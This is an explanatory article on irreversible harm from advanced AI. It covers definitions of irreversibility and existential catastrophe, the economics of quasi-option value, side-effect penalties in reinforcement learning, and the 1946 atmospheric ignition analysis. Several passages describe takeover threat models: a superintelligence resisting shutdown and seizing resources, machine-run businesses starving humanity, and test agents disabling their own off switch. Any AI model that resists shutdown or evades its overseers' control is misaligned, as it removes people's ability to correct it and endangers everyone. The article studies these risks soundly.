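# Irreversible Harm from Advanced AI, up to the Loss of All Life on Earth

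## What irreversible means, and how large a harm can be

Irreversible harm from advanced AI is damage that an AI system causes or helps people cause, and that those left afterwards cannot repair within a stated time without unbearable sacrifice. Some people who warn of such harm mean a lasting loss of human control over machines, others mean the death of every human, and a few mean the end of all life on Earth.

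The philosopher and historian Émile Torres argues in *Would "artificial superintelligence" lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) that the reasons for thinking a superintelligence could wipe out humanity are equally reasons for thinking it "could obliterate the entire biosphere". The harm would be a side effect of the system pursuing its goal. A capable system will try to stay on, because it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and it will seek resources, because they help with almost any goal. A system told to cure cancer might turn the whole planet into laboratories. One told to bring about world peace might fire every nuclear weapon, because there would be no wars without people. If a programmer forbade that, the system might put everyone in suspended animation instead. Torres thinks no list of prohibitions would ever be complete.

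Torres allows that superintelligence may be impossible, but replies that even a small probability weighs heavily when multiplied by a total loss. Nearly all of the argument concerns what such a system would aim at, and much less concerns how it would do it. The nuclear example is a doubtful way to end all life, because microbes live deep underground, where the explosions would hardly reach them.

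A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Torres defines it more strictly, as smarter than any possible human in every domain of interest. A misaligned AI has aims that conflict with what its developers intended. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misalignment from misuse, where the harm comes from the person using the system, which may work exactly as designed. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over the world. This goes well beyond "loss of control" in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where the phrase means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A superintelligence need not be misaligned, and a takeover need not kill anyone, so each step towards Torres's conclusion needs its own evidence.

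### Four questions about a loss

To call a harm irreversible says little until one has answered four questions:

1. What has to be restored?
2. Who is left to restore it?
3. How long do they have?
4. Would a substitute do?

The owner of a burnt book can replace it within days if it was one copy of a printed edition. If it was the only manuscript of a chronicle, whether the loss can be reversed depends on what someone wants back. A historian who wants the text can use a photograph, if anyone took one, but a collector who wants the original parchment cannot get it back. Without a photograph, a transcript or a reader who remembers the contents, the historian cannot recover the text either.

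It is harder to say whether the loss of a species is irreversible, because people may miss the animals themselves, their genes, or their role in the ecosystem. Geneticists with frozen tissue may one day produce something close to the lost animal, but without tissue they have little to copy. If the species was a grazer, a related one might keep the same grassland open, which would satisfy a land manager but not someone who valued the lost species itself. Evolution may also fill the vacant role, though that would take millions of years.

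How much of a language can be recovered depends mostly on who still speaks it. While a few old speakers are alive, a linguist with a recorder can save a great deal at little cost. After they die, only what was recorded or written down can be recovered. Hebrew returned to daily speech after surviving for many centuries mainly in writing and prayer, so a community that has the texts and wants the language can recover something. Speakers of a revived language may disagree about whether it is the old language or a substitute for it.

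Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" but seldom define it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) found that 74.7% of the articles that use the terms substantively give no explicit definition. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that (*AR6 SYR Annex I*). The panel's previous report, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), compared the recovery time with the time the damage took to happen. By that test, most climate change caused by carbon dioxide is irreversible, because the gas stays in the air for so long.

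Both versions count only recovery through natural processes. That suits the study of climate, but it leaves out whether people are there to help. If a hillside would take five hundred years to reseed itself but foresters could replant it in twenty, the IPCC's definition would count the loss of its trees as irreversible over a century, even though people could repair it.

### Impossible, too costly or too slow

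If "irreversible" meant strictly impossible to undo, no event would qualify, not even human extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) that a quantum fluctuation, a chance event at the smallest physical scale, could in principle restore an extinct humanity down to the last atom. The probability is extremely small, but it is above zero. It is therefore more useful to ask how likely recovery is and how much effort it would take.

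The EU code, which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts, lists features that can mark out a systemic risk. They include both lasting changes that need "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" and changes that are permanently irreversible. The difference matters in practice because a repair that costs too much today may become affordable, and people will eventually benefit from a slow recovery. Better technique does little to help when the information needed for a repair is gone, as when the only copy of a manuscript is destroyed or a species dies out and nobody kept a cell. Often nobody can tell beforehand which sort of loss they face, which is one reason to keep a choice open until more is known (economists call the extra value of doing so quasi-option value).

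A harm can also become irreversible well before anyone feels it. A post written for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future, *The Precipice* (2020). Ord counts a delayed catastrophe, such as extreme climate change, as happening when it passes the point of no return, even if the damage comes much later.

### A ladder of scale

How much a harm destroys is a separate matter from whether anyone can undo it. The outcomes that people fear from AI fall roughly into this order:

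| Outcome | What it takes | Who is left to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in US state law | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Nearly everyone |
| Global catastrophe | About a tenth of the world's population affected | Most of humanity |
| Existential catastrophe | Permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential | Possibly billions of people, without the power or means |
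| Human extinction | Every human being dead | Other species, perhaps machines |
| Collapse of complex life | Most or all animals, plants and fungi gone | Microbes, and any surviving remnant, through evolution |
| Total biosphere loss | Every organism dead, including microbes deep underground | No living thing |

The legal threshold comes from California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm of that size in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion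 or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

New York's amended law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), uses the same definition but does not count a fall in the value of shares as lost property. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people (Transparency Coalition, *Guide to the RAISE Act*). Neither state's definition of catastrophic risk depends on whether anyone could undo the damage, so a billion dollars' worth of wrecked buildings that insurers can pay to rebuild meets the test, as do 51 deaths.

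The term "global catastrophe" is used more loosely. Grey and Segerie set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, which today is more than 800 million people, and they count everyone affected, whether or not they die. The Convergence Analysis post also quotes Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who require only "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale".

For larger harms, small differences in wording matter more. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses "omnicide" for events that kill all or almost all humans. A few thousand scattered survivors might eventually repopulate the Earth, so an omnicide in this sense may not mean extinction. In one of the paper's scenarios, nobody intends to kill anyone, but machine-run businesses find that solar panels earn more than crops and cover the farmland with panels, and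 most of the remaining people starve. Forests and whales could survive such an event. Even if every animal, plant and fungus died too, microbes would remain, and for most of the history of life there was little else. Evidence that AI could kill every human therefore falls far short of supporting what Torres claims.

On the lower part of the ladder, a larger harm can be less permanent than a smaller one. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, and the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people. Grey and Segerie class both as catastrophes that allow eventual recovery, which is true for populations and societies but not for the people who died. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such harms "endurable" and gave as examples a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade. He noted that they would still be terminal for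 many individuals and persecuted groups. The disappearance of a language with forty speakers may be permanent, even though it is too small a harm to reach the first row of the table.

Harms on the scale of an existential catastrophe or larger are permanent, either by definition or because no one would be left to repair them. But another intelligent species might evolve after human extinction, and whether that would count as recovery depends on what one thinks was worth restoring.

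### Two definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom distinguished endurable harms from existential risks, which he defined as those that could wipe out the intelligent life that arose on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions can include a world where billions of people go on living, for instance under a global dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow.

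Greaves asks whether to define the catastrophe by the value the world actually loses or by the value it loses in expectation, meaning the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The two definitions give different results in a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime with advanced technology takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. If the catastrophe is defined by expected loss, it occurs on the day of the takeover. Under the actual-loss definition, nobody living under the regime can be sure that an existential catastrophe has happened, because none has if the regime is later overthrown.

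The expected-value definition can be written as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here V is the value of the future and E(V) is its expected value before the event. E_C(V) is the expected value if C happens, and E_X(V) is the expected value if humanity dies out at once and painlessly. The factor α is a large fraction; Greaves mentions 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable. In an invented example, the future is worth 100 in expectation, extinction 0, a lasting dictatorship 2, and an overthrown one 100. If the dictatorship has a 99% chance of lasting, the expected value after the takeover is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or 2.98. The loss is about 97, which is above the threshold of 90 set by an α of 90%.

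Events that reveal harm without causing it complicate the calculation of E_C(V). Suppose that only the dictator's inner circle knows the regime is permanent, and that the public then finds out. Hopes for the future would collapse, even though the takeover did the damage and the discovery did none. Greaves therefore prefers to calculate what an event would cause and set aside what it would only reveal. She leans towards the expected-value approach overall, but says her arguments are not conclusive. The approach has a clear advantage for claims about AI, because a warning that a harm will be permanent has to be given in advance, when only probabilities are available.

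Neither of Greaves's approaches requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a sadist who, in this century, creates more tortured people than are expected to live after 2200. The sadist then dies, and life returns to normal. The loss of value could equal that from extinction, though the catastrophe would be over within a lifetime or so. Greaves thinks one might require permanence to exclude such cases, since the catastrophes people actually worry about would lower the value of the whole future.

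All these definitions centre on humanity, or on intelligent life. Greaves counts effects on animals, but she measures a catastrophe against the value of humanity's future, which excludes anything that would exist whether or not humanity continued, such as the pleasures of aliens whom nobody has met. Wild animals that would have outlived humanity seem to be excluded too. She also holds that if the Earth became uninhabitable while people did equally well on other planets, their absence from Earth should not count as an existential catastrophe. In that case, if machines sterilised the Earth after an evacuation, the loss might not count at all under these definitions.

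European regulation gives slightly more attention to the rest of the biosphere. The *Code of Practice* includes the environment and non-human welfare among the examples developers should draw on when identifying systemic risks. Neither is among the four risks it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

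## The Hells Canyon dam: when irreversibility should change a decision

Economists learned much of what they know about the cost of an irreversible choice from a dispute over a dam in Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon. By 1967, a power company already had three dams there. As Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, a group of private utilities, a public power agency and the federal Department of the Interior each wanted to build another downstream, at or near a site called High Mountain Sheep. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, chose the private plan. The Interior Department challenged the decision in court, partly because it thought its own plan would better protect migrating fish.

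In June 1967 the Supreme Court voted six to two to send the case back to the commission. The commission had compared the rival dams with each other but had hardly considered whether the public might be better off with no dam. The ruling stopped the dam temporarily but did not ban it, as Taylor Bailey (2017) notes. Congress barred new dams on that stretch of the river in 1975.

After the commission reopened the case, the economist John Krutilla testified as an expert in 1969. In 1958 he and Otto Eckstein had published a study of earlier dam plans for the canyon, in which they counted electricity, flood control and navigation but treated the beauty of wild country as outside economics. Krutilla came to regret this, and in 1967 he argued that people who would be distressed to lose a landscape suffer a real loss, even if they never visit it, and that economists should count that loss like any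 other. He also pointed out that officials can put off damming a canyon but cannot restore the original once they have dammed it.

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti modelled the choice in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972). By Banzhaf's account, they assumed that the dam's benefits would shrink as other sources of power became cheaper, and that the value of the wild canyon would grow. If the dam could be removed at will, the best plan would be to build it while power was expensive and remove it afterwards. But they assumed that it could not be removed, so the gains of the early years had to make up for the losses in all the later ones. They calculated that preservation would be the better choice if the undammed canyon was worth at least $52,000 to $147,000 in the first year, depending on the assumptions. That was a fraction of the best estimates of its value for recreation.

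### What waiting is worth

This argument works even if everyone knows what will happen. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the case where nobody yet knows what the wild land is worth but people will know more later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD credits both papers with the idea of quasi-option value, which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

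A hypothetical valley shows where this value comes from. A dam built there today would be worth 60 units. The undammed valley is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. If the planner waits one period, a survey will show which, but the dam will then be worth only 50.

| Choice | If the valley is worth 0 | If the valley is worth 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Never build | 0 | 100 | 50 |
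| Wait for the survey, then choose | 50 | 100 | 75 |

A planner who forgets about the survey compares 60 for the dam with 50 for the valley, and builds. A planner who waits will build only if the valley turns out to be worthless, and so gets 75 on average. Without the survey, waiting would be worth just 50, because the late dam pays 50 and the valley is worth 50 on average. The other 25 comes from learning, and that is the quasi-option value. (Economists already used "option value" for what people will pay to keep a choice open because they dislike risk. The planner here has no dislike of risk and simply takes averages, hence the "quasi".)

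Waiting does not always win. If delay reduces the dam's value by d, the average from waiting is

½ × (60 − d) + ½ × 100 = 80 − d/2

This drops below 60 when d is more than 40, so the planner should then build at once. With the delay cost back at 10, waiting beats building as long as the valley has more than a one-in-five chance of being worth 100. At exactly one in five, waiting is as good as building, even though the valley's expected value is 20, a third of what the dam would pay today. So a planner can have good reason to wait even when the dam looks much better on present knowledge.

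Anthony Fisher later listed three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty about costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one choice that cannot be undone. The information must also arrive before the planner has to decide. If the survey took two periods and the licence to build ran out after one, the planner would have to choose without its results, and waiting would be worth 50 again.

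The value of waiting also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is reasonable for a wildlife survey, but engineers might be able to find out whether salmon can get past a new kind of dam only by building one. In that case a planner would learn nothing by waiting, and a small trial dam on a side stream might be worth more than years of delay. Likewise, a pause in AI development could be worth a great deal if researchers can learn how to control very capable systems by studying the ones they already have. But they would learn little from a complete halt if they had to build more capable systems to find out.

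### "Serious or irreversible damage"

Lawmakers rarely have numbers like these. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, a government facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is a well-known statement of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a grave harm before the proof is complete. It is fairly mild, because it rules out only one excuse for doing nothing and applies only to cost-effective measures.

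The word "or" is a problem because, read literally, it covers damage that is irreversible but trivial. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every decision is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can't get the afternoon back. A government can replace a highway, but it can't change how it used the land last May. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it.

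In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and examines how writers on precaution use them. In the thermodynamic sense, nearly everything that happens is irreversible, including the cooling of a cup of tea. After discussions with Manson, the law professor J.B. Ruhl (2007) wrote in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance* that all systems are irreversible, and that the practical question is how hard it would be to return to roughly the old course. In the worst cases, this may take more effort than a society can manage. Ruhl also objects to treating irreversible change as bad by definition. The doctors who eradicated smallpox, for example, hoped the result would last.

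If every act counts as irreversible, irreversibility can't help us choose between acts, so defenders of precaution have to narrow the test. One way is to consider the size of the loss. Sunstein observes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, and losing a tiny forest with no wildlife might be too, but neither calls for a special legal principle. Losing a large forest full of animals is different. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but counts for little on its own.

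They can also ask whether anything could replace what is lost. An artificial watercourse is no substitute for a wild river if people value the river for its origins and history. Money is no substitute either. People can limit what they will pay to save a species without regarding the species and the money as the same sort of thing. The lack of a substitute explains why losing a species differs from losing an afternoon, though Sunstein admits that it does not determine how much precaution a government should take.

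The invented valley suggests a more exact test, which is whether repair would cost enough to change the decision. Suppose the planner could build at once and, if the valley proved valuable, remove the dam and restore the valley. If removal were free, building at once would bring 60 in one case and 100 in the other, an average of 80, compared with 75 for waiting. If removal cost 10, the two choices would be equal, and at any higher price the planner should wait. Delay can therefore be justified even when the loss is repairable, and in this example a repair bill of just over a tenth of the valley's value is enough.

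Dams can be more reversible than economists assumed in 1972. By 2024 contractors had removed four dams from the Klamath River in Oregon and California, and within weeks salmon were swimming upstream of the old dam sites. Removing a dam may satisfy people who wanted the fish, but it does not bring back a valley that had never been flooded.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein restated the precautionary principle in these economic terms. Regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. The American judge Richard Posner used this reasoning to argue for modest early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, because they would make it cheaper to stop or slow global warming later if that proved necessary.

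The timing of the information also matters in American law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve, and courts have required them to do so before making the commitment. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, Judge Stephen Breyer argued that courts should often halt a project if the agency has not studied its effects properly. Officials seldom tear down what they have nearly finished, so a study completed at that stage is unlikely to change the decision.

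Courts do not halt every such project, because stopping can also do lasting damage. An order against a logging road might prevent foresters from removing diseased trees and so let the infection spread. Sunstein finds the same difficulty in climate policy. Countries that burn less coal may build more nuclear plants, which carry their own permanent risks, and companies cannot recover the money they spend on cleaner equipment. Some economists have therefore argued that irreversibility justifies investing less in cutting emissions, the opposite of Posner's conclusion. Sunstein thinks the likely losses from climate change justify the spending, but he bases that view on a comparison of the losses on both sides, not on irreversibility alone.

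### The people who die during a delay

Slowing down AI could also cause permanent harm. If a more capable system would have produced better medicine sooner, some people will die who might have lived. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and concludes that for them "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

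In Bostrom's simplest model, launching a superintelligence raises life expectancy even when the risk of catastrophe is close to 97%. If people have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would give them 1,400, then a 3% chance of success gives them an expected 42 years. Among other things, this calculation ignores who gets the extra years and whether the thousandth is worth as much as the fortieth. Bostrom's later models include some of these factors, and under many assumptions he favours moving fast until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment. According to a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, judging which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. Bostrom had meant to cover the impersonal view, which is concerned with reducing existential risk and does not limit itself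 to people now alive, but he set it aside.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. The people alive today who might gain from better medicine are also the people who would die in a catastrophe.

The theory of quasi-option value can count the deaths that a delay would cause as a loss from waiting, like the 10 that the planner loses in the valley. If the loss is large enough, the planner should go ahead. We can roughly estimate how large it would have to be. About 60 million people die each year, out of more than 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it was switched on, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. During a year's delay, about 0.7% of the people now alive would then die who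 could have been saved. Counting only people now alive, and each life equally, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

If the medicine came more slowly or saved fewer people, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify a year's delay. If future generations count, a much smaller reduction would be enough, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while the delay would do them very little harm.

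But a delay is only worthwhile if it reduces the risk. If researchers learn nothing about control during a pause, people die waiting and the risk stays the same. If one country pauses and another carries on, the chance to choose may be gone before anyone has learned enough to make the choice. And if a pause became a ban that nobody could lift, it would destroy the option it was supposed to preserve. The central question is therefore how much a year of waiting would reduce the risk, and nobody has measured that well.

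Flexibility can also be dangerous. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who made sure he could not follow the Sirens' song. A government that expects to be tempted into a reckless race for AI might have reason to bind itself in advance, even though it would lose some freedom to respond to new information.

### Measuring irreversibility in a machine

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind tried to make irreversibility into something that a program could calculate. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect rewards. An agent that gets a reward for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned the vase. Designers cannot list everything that an agent should leave alone, so the researchers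 looked for a general penalty. At each step the agent would receive

reward − β × d

where d measures how far its actions have changed the world for the worse, and β sets how heavily that counts. Unlike a ban on irreversible acts, a penalty allows exceptions. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

An obvious choice for d is to check whether the agent could still get back to a chosen comparison state, such as the room as it was at the start. But then any irreversible act earns the full penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Having broken one, it has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability deals with this by counting how much the agent has put out of reach:

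d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here c is the current state of the world, and b is the baseline state it is compared with. The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. R(x; y) is the reachability of y from x. In the simplest version, this is the probability that the agent, doing its best, would ever get from x to y. In another version, each extra step lowers reachability slightly, so a state ten steps away counts as less reachable than one a single step away. The "max" means that the formula counts only losses of reachability, so making one state easier to reach doesn't offset making another harder to reach.

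Suppose a room has two vases, which the agent can break but not mend. The room has three possible states: two whole vases, one, or none. The baseline is two whole vases, from which the agent could reach all three states.

| Whole vases left | States still reachable | Penalty for losing the baseline | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Two, one, none | 0 | 0 |
| One | One, none | 1 | 1/3 |
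| None | None | 1 | 2/3 |

The agent loses access to a third of the states when one vase is broken, and to another third when the second is broken. The formula thus quantifies the magnitude that Sunstein asks about.

The researchers tested such penalties in gridworlds, which are simple environments made of squares. In one, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push it into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. Strictly speaking, even the sideways push was irreversible, because an agent that pushed the box back would end up on the other side of it. This is a small example of Sunstein's complaint that everything is irreversible. The simpler penalty was the same for both moves, so agents with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty nearly always chose the longer route and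 pushed the box to the side.

The choice of baseline also caused problems. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, agents with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because once the human ate it the starting state could no longer be reached. When they instead compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because it would have been smashed without them. The version that worked best in these tests compared the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that one step, and followed both forward in time to catch delayed effects.

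Even this method has gaps. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash that spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. In a test with the do-nothing baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their own off switch. Agents penalised for gains as well left it alone, but that penalty can discourage useful changes. The formula also gives every state equal weight, although people care far more about some than others. The researchers suggested adding weights learned from human feedback, which would require people to say what they most wanted to be able to restore.

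The exact calculation requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical in anything more complicated than a gridworld. In 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a broader measure called attainable utility.

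## The 1946 calculation that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether an explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because the only direct way to find out was to set one off. The planner in the invented valley, by contrast, could wait for a survey before deciding.

The fire they feared was nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the Sun. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested that a fission explosion might start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Edward Teller took up the idea. A group including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski met at Berkeley in July 1942, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). A bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen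 in the sea. Teller's calculations suggested that this was possible, and he took his concerns to Bethe and other colleagues, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Igniting the atmosphere would have killed all life on Earth. Fusing all the nitrogen in the atmosphere would have released roughly 2 × 10³² joules, tens of thousands of times the energy needed to boil away the oceans.

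### Heat gained and heat lost

In LA-602, a Los Alamos report dated August 14, 1946, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. The report came 13 months after Trinity, the first nuclear test, so it can't show exactly what the physicists had worked out beforehand. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943 but did not publish it. In October 1945, while arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe to test, Teller told Fermi that the risks had been greater at Trinity because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. His position on the hydrogen bomb gave him a reason to stress the difference.

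The method resembles asking whether damp wood will burn. A reaction spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The authors therefore calculated a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

Above 1, the reaction dies out.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" treats the reaction between two nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous source of energy. It assumes that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when the two nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). How often the reaction happens depends on its cross section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured this for nitrogen, so the paper assumes 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), about the geometric size of the nuclei, as if every collision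 led to a reaction. This follows the paper's policy of exaggerating the danger wherever there was uncertainty. The paper also considers whether steam from a heated ocean could add dangerous amounts of hydrogen to the air, and finds that the hydrogen's reactions with nitrogen would be no worse than those already assumed.

The main energy loss is through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes and doesn't help keep the reaction going.

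In these calculations the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The lowest safety factor was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). The gains are proportional to the cross section, so a true value of 3.2 barns would have eliminated this thin margin, which is why the authors wanted better measurements. Later experiments suggest that the true value is probably below 1 barn, which would at least double the margin.

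A bomb would also have had to heat the air to that temperature. The alpha particles would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so the bomb would need to heat a sphere of at least that radius. The 1946 paper estimated that this would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of material, even if all the energy went into heating the air. In practice, at most 1% of it would. At Trinity, about one kilogram of plutonium underwent fission, roughly 100 million times too little.

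"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" suggests that a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because it would lose less of its energy as radiation. But it also describes a further safeguard. In a large volume of hot air, escaping light would collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy, so a spreading reaction would lose heat faster as it grew.

They still wrote that "some other less simple mode of burning" remained a distant possibility. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations.

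Bethe (1946) had already made a simpler case in public, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that an atomic bomb would heat the air or water around it to about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star was at about 20 million. Even at that temperature, the reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take millions of years to use up the carbon. The Sun stays hot because its radiation escapes so slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water would lose its heat almost at once. Bethe did not think the argument went far beyond existing knowledge, since the particles would have less energy than those physicists already studied in laboratories. He still thought a detailed check would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

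Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who knew little about nuclear reactions, was less comfortable. Before the underwater test planned for 1946, he warned that even the best minds could not imagine everything that might happen in new territory.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, examined what it would take to make such a reaction spread. They concluded that neither the air nor the sea could sustain one under any circumstances. If the oceans had 20 times as much deuterium as they do, a bomb of 20 million megatons might ignite them. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons.

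### Compton's three in a million

Many accounts of Trinity say that the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck as writing that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was "slightly less".

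Three in a million was the most that Compton would accept, and Buck did not say exactly what the calculation gave. It would be an odd coincidence if the result had fallen just below his limit. LA-602 contains no probability. A safety factor of 1.6 means that losses exceed gains by 60% under the worst assumptions, which can't be directly converted into a chance of disaster.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin* as an estimate of the risk. Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that there had never been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, also called ignition "completely impossible", even for bombs of unrealistically high yield.

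Bethe had put it less strongly soon after the war, when Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, he said that before Trinity he had been completely certain that the atmosphere would not ignite, and had worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail. Others at the test at least joked about the possibility, and Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, saw the flash last longer than he expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

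Compton may well have named a limit to Buck, and perhaps to his colleagues during the war. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also describes the figure as a condition for going ahead. But the evidence that anyone calculated a probability close to that figure is very weak. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's.

### When the calculation may be wrong

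Bethe was right that the air would either burn or not, whatever anyone believed. But the physicists could have been wrong about which. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A), the number an expert's report gives, is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't.

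Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks catastrophe unlikely, and again says one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

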